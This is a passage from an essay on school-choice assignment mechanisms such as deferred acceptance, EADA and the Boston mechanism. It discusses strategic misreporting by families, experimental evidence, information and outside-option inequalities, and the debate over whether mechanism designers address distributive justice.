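Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test told the truth less often. Under EADA, they also tended to get worse schools, though this result is no longer statistically significant when the economists use the longer version of the test. So there was no sign that EADA helps people who reason better at the expense of others. But these parents played once, without knowing anyone else's plans or seeing past results, and parents in a real city would have more information.

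False lists also removed much of the efficiency advantage that had made the two manipulable rules attractive. With truthful lists, RM would have placed the average participant about one school higher than DA did, but with the lists people submitted, the lead was only half a school. EADA's lead fell from 0.28 to 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and its justified envy was twice DA's.

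An earlier experiment was much more favourable to EADA. Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) compared it with DA in groups of five who played 20 rounds and knew everyone's preferences and priorities. As Freer and colleagues report, 67 per cent told the truth under EADA and 44 per cent under DA. The share of efficient assignments was 6 per cent under DA and between 44 and 80 per cent under EADA, depending on how participants consented to waive their priorities.

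Freer and colleagues think honesty explains much of the gap. When they replaced some of the parents' lists with true ones, so that 70 per cent were truthful, EADA's share of efficient assignments rose from 3 to 33 per cent. It reached 72 per cent when 90 per cent of the lists were truthful. Practice probably doesn't explain the greater honesty in the earlier experiment, since truth-telling under EADA stayed flat over the 20 rounds.

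Each experiment used a very artificial market, and the one with parents used a single set of preferences and priorities, so we can't use either to predict how often families in a particular city would lie. The parents' experiment also leaves out the simple advice officials can give under DA, that families can't gain by lying. Under EADA or RM, officials could say only that lying is likely to backfire.

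### Is a rule safe if the best lie is hard to compute?

The computer scientists John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick (1989) suggested that the difficulty of computing a successful manipulation might also keep voters honest. They found a voting rule under which it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter can get her candidate elected with a false ballot, even if she knows every other ballot. Roughly, this means that no known method can decide the question quickly in every case as the number of candidates grows.

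The argument that difficulty deters manipulation is awkward for school choice, because the best list under the Boston mechanism is also hard to find, and reformers counted that against it. Difficulty deters everyone equally only if nobody has better information, advice or computing power. If some families do, difficulty stops others from competing with them and may widen their advantage. When every parent can find a profitable lie, at least no family is disadvantaged by a lack of skill.

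NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and a family needs only a list that does better than its true ranking, not the best possible one. Tasnim and colleagues could not derive a best reply under RM's usual aim of minimising average rank, but their simple strategy, which needs only a ranking of schools by popularity, still gave strategic students an advantage.

### Are the gains too small to matter?

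Ortega and Klein think it is unclear whether families would bother to lie under RM. By lying, the average student could gain less than one place on her list in markets with random preferences and less than two in the Budapest data, and she would risk a worse school. If only a few families tried it, a city might reasonably accept their small gains in return for better placements overall. For any given set of lists, EADA never places a student at a school she ranked below the one DA would give her, so switching from DA to EADA can hurt a truthful family only if other families change their lists.

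The averages do not rule out individual gains from lying or harm to other students. Student 16 gained one place by lying under EADA, and student 18 lost two as a result. Tasnim and colleagues also argue that Ortega and Klein's test understates the problem because it assumes students lie in a uniform way and schools are equally popular.

Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on how much a city gains. EADA improved the average rank by about 0.1 in Budapest, where Ortega and Klein assumed truthful lists, and by the same amount in the experiment with parents. If a gain of one place for a few manipulators is too small to worry about, a tenth of a place for the average student is hardly a strong reason to give up strategy-proofness. RM's gain of half a place is a better reason, at least where priorities are only lottery numbers, but some parents in the experiment gained by lying under RM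 on their first attempt and without help.

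## Which disadvantages does strategy-proofness leave in place?

Suppose a city uses DA, lets families list as many schools as they like, and every family ranks the schools truthfully. Two children with the same ranking and the same priorities then have the same chances, however little their parents understand the rule. Children can still have unequal access to good schools, because some parents may know more about the schools, live closer to the best ones, or be able to pay for a private one.

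### Not knowing which schools are good

The definition of strategy-proofness assumes that every family has a true ranking to submit. *School choice with asymmetric information* (Kloosterman and Troyan, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, informed students know how they would rank the schools, while uninformed students cannot tell the schools apart but know that others can.

A small example shows why this matters under DA. A good school and a bad one have 100 seats each, and neither gives anyone priority. Of 200 families, 100 know which school is which and rank the good one first. The other 100 guess, and half of them guess right. The good school has 150 applicants for 100 seats, and a lottery admits two in three. About 67 children from informed families get in, and about 33 from the other families. If the city had assigned all the seats by lottery without asking for rankings, each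 group would have got about 50 seats at the good school.

An uninformed parent who thinks this through will realise that whichever school admits her child is twice as likely to be the bad one as the good one. Kloosterman and Troyan call this the curse of acceptance, after the winner's curse in auctions, where winning suggests that the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In their own, more extreme example, three informed students and one uninformed student compete for four schools with one seat each, and would all rank the schools the same way if fully informed. Across the 24 equally likely rankings, the uninformed student gets the worst school in 23 cases and the third-best in the other, whatever list she submits. Low priority explains part of this, but Kloosterman and Troyan find that in this setting uninformed students do worse than average whatever their priority.

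Informed students can still safely tell the truth. But the usual advice to list schools in order of preference doesn't help a parent who has no such order, and her best list may depend on details she could hardly know. In another of the paper's examples, two other students swap places in one school's priority order, which reverses the order in which the uninformed student should rank two other schools, even though her own priorities stay the same. In a large market with a separate lottery at each school, uninformed students can do no better than to rank first the school where they drew the best number, which is the sort of calculation DA was supposed to make unnecessary.

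A student may also regret her assignment as soon as she sees it. Kloosterman and Troyan point out that more than 5,000 students in New York appealed their DA assignments in 2004, including 300 who had received their stated first choice. Some of those families may have moved or changed their minds, so the appeals are only suggestive evidence of regret.

One proposed remedy is to give every child a secure school, meaning one with enough seats for her and everyone who has higher priority there. An uninformed family can rank that school first and be certain of a seat. In the large-market model behind this proposal, school choice without secure schools leaves uninformed students worse off than if the city had assigned them to schools itself. With secure schools, they do as well as under city assignment, and informed students whose tastes differ can still gain by choosing.

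That guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the model, an uninformed child's secure school is as likely to be good as bad. But if a city assigns secure schools by address, a child in a poor neighbourhood may be given a weak one. Kloosterman and Troyan note that a city could use other criteria. The model also divides families into those who know their own ranking and those who know nothing, but most parents are surely somewhere in between.

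### Addresses and tests

DA is strategy-proof under any set of priorities, so adopting it doesn't determine which students should have priority. In 1988, Boston's superintendent proposed school choice as a way to give every student a "high-quality desegregated education". *Unequal Assignments to Public Schools and the Limits of School Choice* (Laverde, 2020) examines how close the city had come to that goal by 2010–12, when it had been using DA for several years and families could list as many schools as they liked.

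Among the 6,358 pre-kindergarten applicants Laverde studied, white children went to schools with higher test scores than black and Hispanic children did. The gap was at least as large as it would have been if the city had ignored families' rankings and sent children to the nearest school with room.

To find out why, Laverde used families' lists to estimate their preferences, then reran the assignment under different conditions. Moving one black or Hispanic child at a time to the address of a randomly chosen white child closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. Keeping the children's addresses but giving their parents white families' preferences closed about 30 per cent. Abolishing both the priority for children within a mile of a school and the limits on which schools a family could list made no significant difference.

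The disadvantage in Boston therefore came mainly from travel, and neighbourhood priority had little to do with it. This may not be true elsewhere. Sönmez describes the years from 2005 to 2013 as a de facto elimination of neighbourhood priority in Boston, an unintended result of how the city filled its seats. Abolishing a priority that has so little effect will not change much. The priority could matter a great deal where a good school fills up with children who live nearby. Test scores reflect who attends a school as well as how well it teaches, so the gap in teaching may be larger or smaller than the gap in scores.

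Laverde's result raises a difficulty for the sixth premise of the argument for protection, that schools should be judged by families' own preferences. A mother who ranks a weak school first because it is the only one her child can easily reach is telling the truth, and DA may well assign her child there, but this does nothing to reduce her disadvantage. Laverde estimates that if black and Hispanic parents faced white parents' average travel costs, their children would get schools that these parents liked better on average and that had higher scores.

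Tests raise a similar problem. When England made it safe to apply to selective schools, the children who benefited tended to be the richer ones, who score higher. *Meritocracy and Its Discontents* (2024) presents a comparable result from a model that compares a system in which each applicant applies to one school with a central system that uses ranked lists. Under the central system, at least as many applicants try for the most prestigious school, because a rejection there no longer rules out the other schools. Applicants from the urban area around that school then take a larger share of the seats at all schools.

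### Somewhere else to go

Parents who can pay for a private school risk less when they apply to a popular public one. *Centralized School Choice with Unequal Outside Options* (Akbarpour, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects other families. Its main example has three public schools, which all families rank in the same order and which give no family priority. Half the families have an outside option that they prefer to every public school except the top one.

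Suppose there are 200 families and 50 seats at each school. For families without an outside option, the top school is worth 1, the middle one 0.6 and the bottom one 0. Under DA, every family ranks the top school first. Under Boston, families with an outside option still do, but three quarters of the others rank the middle school first because it is safer.

| Chance of a place | Outside option, DA | Outside option, Boston | No outside option, DA | No outside option, Boston |
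|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top school | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Middle school | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| Bottom school | – | – | 25% | 40% |
| Outside option | 75% | 60% | – | – |

Families without an outside option expect 0.55 under DA and 0.40 under Boston. Under Boston, they play safe to avoid the bottom school, but so many do this that they compete with each other for the middle one. This happens even though every family knows the rule and its own chances and submits its best list.

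Akbarpour and colleagues prove a general version for cases where everyone ranks the schools alike and ties are broken at random. They compare rules that treat applicants alike, never punish a student for ranking a school higher, and leave no wanted seat empty. Among these, a student is sure to do at least as well under a manipulable rule as under a strategy-proof one if and only if she has an outside option. Students without one may do worse, but in a second example everyone prefers the Boston mechanism. In that example, two thirds of the students have an outside option worth almost as much to them as the middle school. They all gamble on the top school, so the students without the option are certain of a place at the middle one.

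New Haven's switch to DA in 2019 let the economists look for this behaviour. Some children in the city's pre-kindergartens could stay on at the same school, while others had to go wherever the assignment process placed them. Under Boston, 52 per cent of applicants who could stay ranked a high-scoring school first, compared with 34 per cent of those who could not. Under DA the figures were 33 and 32 per cent. The gap between the two groups in places at high-scoring schools also disappeared.

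The gap closed, as the theory predicts. In the example, DA should close it by making families without a fallback bolder, but in New Haven their first choices hardly changed, and families with a fallback became less ambitious. The economists' method can allow for this by assuming that both groups would have become less ambitious by the same amount without the switch. That assumption is hard to check with only 124 applicants who had a fallback under Boston and 80 under DA. The fallback was a public school place, so the study is also only indirect evidence about private schools.

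DA removes the advantage that a fallback gives a family inside the public system, but the family still has the fallback. Removing that advantage may also reduce efficiency. *School Segregation and Outside Options* (2025) finds that when students agree on which schools are better, assignments that are efficient before the lottery tend to send students with better outside options to better schools. A city that wants rich and poor children in the same schools may therefore have to give up some of that efficiency.

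### Families who can choose their district

A rule can be strategy-proof only for the schools it covers. Suppose a family likes Ash best, then Birch, then Cedar. Ash and Cedar are in its own district, Birch is in the next one, and both districts use DA. The family could get into Birch, but a child can enrol in only one district. If the family stays in its own district and misses Ash, it gets Cedar. It can rank truthfully within either district, but choosing between the districts is a gamble much like the one families faced under the Boston mechanism.

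A family that can move between districts can also exploit differences in their assignment rules. Under the Boston mechanism, it may be able to secure a seat at Birch by ranking the school first, even when deferred acceptance would give that seat to a child with higher priority. The family may therefore choose the district with the manipulable rule when that helps, while neighbours who cannot move must accept their own district's rule.

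Gonczarowski and colleagues point out that moving legally takes money. They cite an estimate that parents pay 2.1 per cent more for a house in a district whose average test score is 5 per cent higher. Other parents use a false address, and some have gone to prison for it. In large random markets, the economists find that some students would gain and others would lose if somebody else became able to move. This holds for every combination of student types they consider, so it is hard to say in general who suffers when others can move.

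### Is strategic skill an unfair way to win a place?

All of these advantages remain when the rule changes, so one might ask why strategic skill should be singled out. One reason is that the child did not choose her parents and cannot fill in the form herself. Siblings and distance also have at least some connection with the purpose of a school place, while skill with the form has none. If two children want a school equally and have the same priority there, but only one has a parent who knows to rank it first, it is hard to name a public purpose served by admitting that child over the other.

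Some people regard strategising as a legitimate form of effort. Parents who visit schools and ask questions are, after all, doing what we normally want parents to do. But it matters what they are finding out. Learning that a school has a good music teacher can bring a musical child to the right place. Learning how many other families will rank it first only helps one child get in ahead of another. DA still rewards the first sort of research and makes the second pointless. (The curse of acceptance complicates this a little, since research into quality also takes seats from the uninformed when everyone wants the same things.)

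The stronger defence is that a family shows how much it wants a school by risking its first choice on it. This can help even sincere students, as in the lottery examples. But a family's willingness to take the risk also depends on what happens if it loses. In the example with outside options, all the families with a fallback ask for the top school, while three quarters of the others avoid the risk, though the example does not assume that they want the school less. Paying for a seat would have the same defect, since a high bid may reflect either a strong preference or a large income.

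A district could try to openly favour students who rank a school higher, as Taiwan does by deducting points from a student's exam score at schools lower on her list. But *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice* proves that such a scheme cannot both change who gets in and make it safe for students to rank schools truthfully. A student could improve her priority at a safer school by leaving more selective schools she prefers off her list, so the scheme would reward her for knowing which schools to omit.

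### Could the city advise parents instead?

The leader of the West Zone Parents Group had wanted staff to advise families instead. New Haven tried something similar in 2020, after adopting DA, by warning applicants whose lists put the child at high risk of getting no place. According to Akbarpour and colleagues, applicants responded by adding schools to their lists.

Advice may help most where changing the assignment rule does nothing. In the example with one good school and one bad one, telling all 200 families which is which would raise the uninformed children's chance of a good place from a third to a half. The informed children's chance would fall from two thirds to a half, so their parents have no obvious reason to share what they know, and the district would have to inform families itself. Neal and Root (2023) argue that we should not be surprised when parents know little about the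 schools on offer, and discuss policies to improve both parents' information and the schools. Improving the schools matters because information alone does not add seats at the good one.

Even the best advice cannot fully solve the strategic problem. Families without an outside option expected 0.40 under Boston even though they were already playing optimally, and an adviser could only confirm that three quarters of them should avoid the top school. Correcting mistaken beliefs about admission chances, which were common in New Haven, would not help them. Switching to DA would help, because a family without an outside option could then ask for the top school without hurting its chances at other schools.

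### Did the designers solve the wrong problem?

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, argues that mechanism design can overlook the distributive justice at stake in reforms like Boston's. In Sönmez's account, the gap arises when the goals economists build into a rule differ from policymakers' goals. This plausibly happened in Boston, where the superintendent in 1988 wanted good, desegregated schools for everyone. The 2005 reform introduced a rule that nobody could game, but the larger argument about busing and zones continued separately.

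Hitzig's subtitle links mechanism design with ideal theories of justice, which describe what would be fair in a society that was already more or less just. The comparison seems apt. Protecting truthful families might be nearly all an assignment rule needs to do to be fair in a city with decent schools in every neighbourhood, but it leaves most of the unfairness in place in a city like the one Laverde studied.

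Sönmez replies that a designer should work out what an institution is for and fix whatever defeats that purpose, without imposing her own goals. If only one rule meets the officials' goals, he thinks no gap arises. If several do, she should show the officials a representative selection of those rules and stay neutral between reasonable values. He gives a similar answer to the worry that a designed rule may unfairly favour some groups, for which he cites van Basshuysen's *Markets, Market Algorithms, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022).

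The economists had good reason to solve only the part of the problem they were given. They were unelected and had no authority to redraw Boston's school zones or build schools. If they had waited for the city to agree on what justice required, the system might have gone on for years penalizing parents who ranked schools honestly.

The claim about a single rule is less convincing. Even where DA is the only rule that is both stable and strategy-proof, that doesn't show whether the officials' priorities are fair. A designer who takes the priorities as given leaves out that question, which may matter most to a poor child. It also matters who gets to say what the institution is for. Few people commented at Boston's hearing in June 2005, and parents without time to strategise probably couldn't attend. Sönmez accepts that his approach may be the wrong one when an institution's mission has serious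 flaws.

Some economists want their field to do more about inequality. Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design*, argues that mechanism design has not done enough to develop a general theory of markets in which policymakers care about inequality. Until it does, designers can reasonably limit themselves to the assignment rule, as long as they tell officials what changing the rule will not do. Boston's planning team promised a level playing field, but it would have been more accurate to say that the new rule would remove one of several disadvantages.
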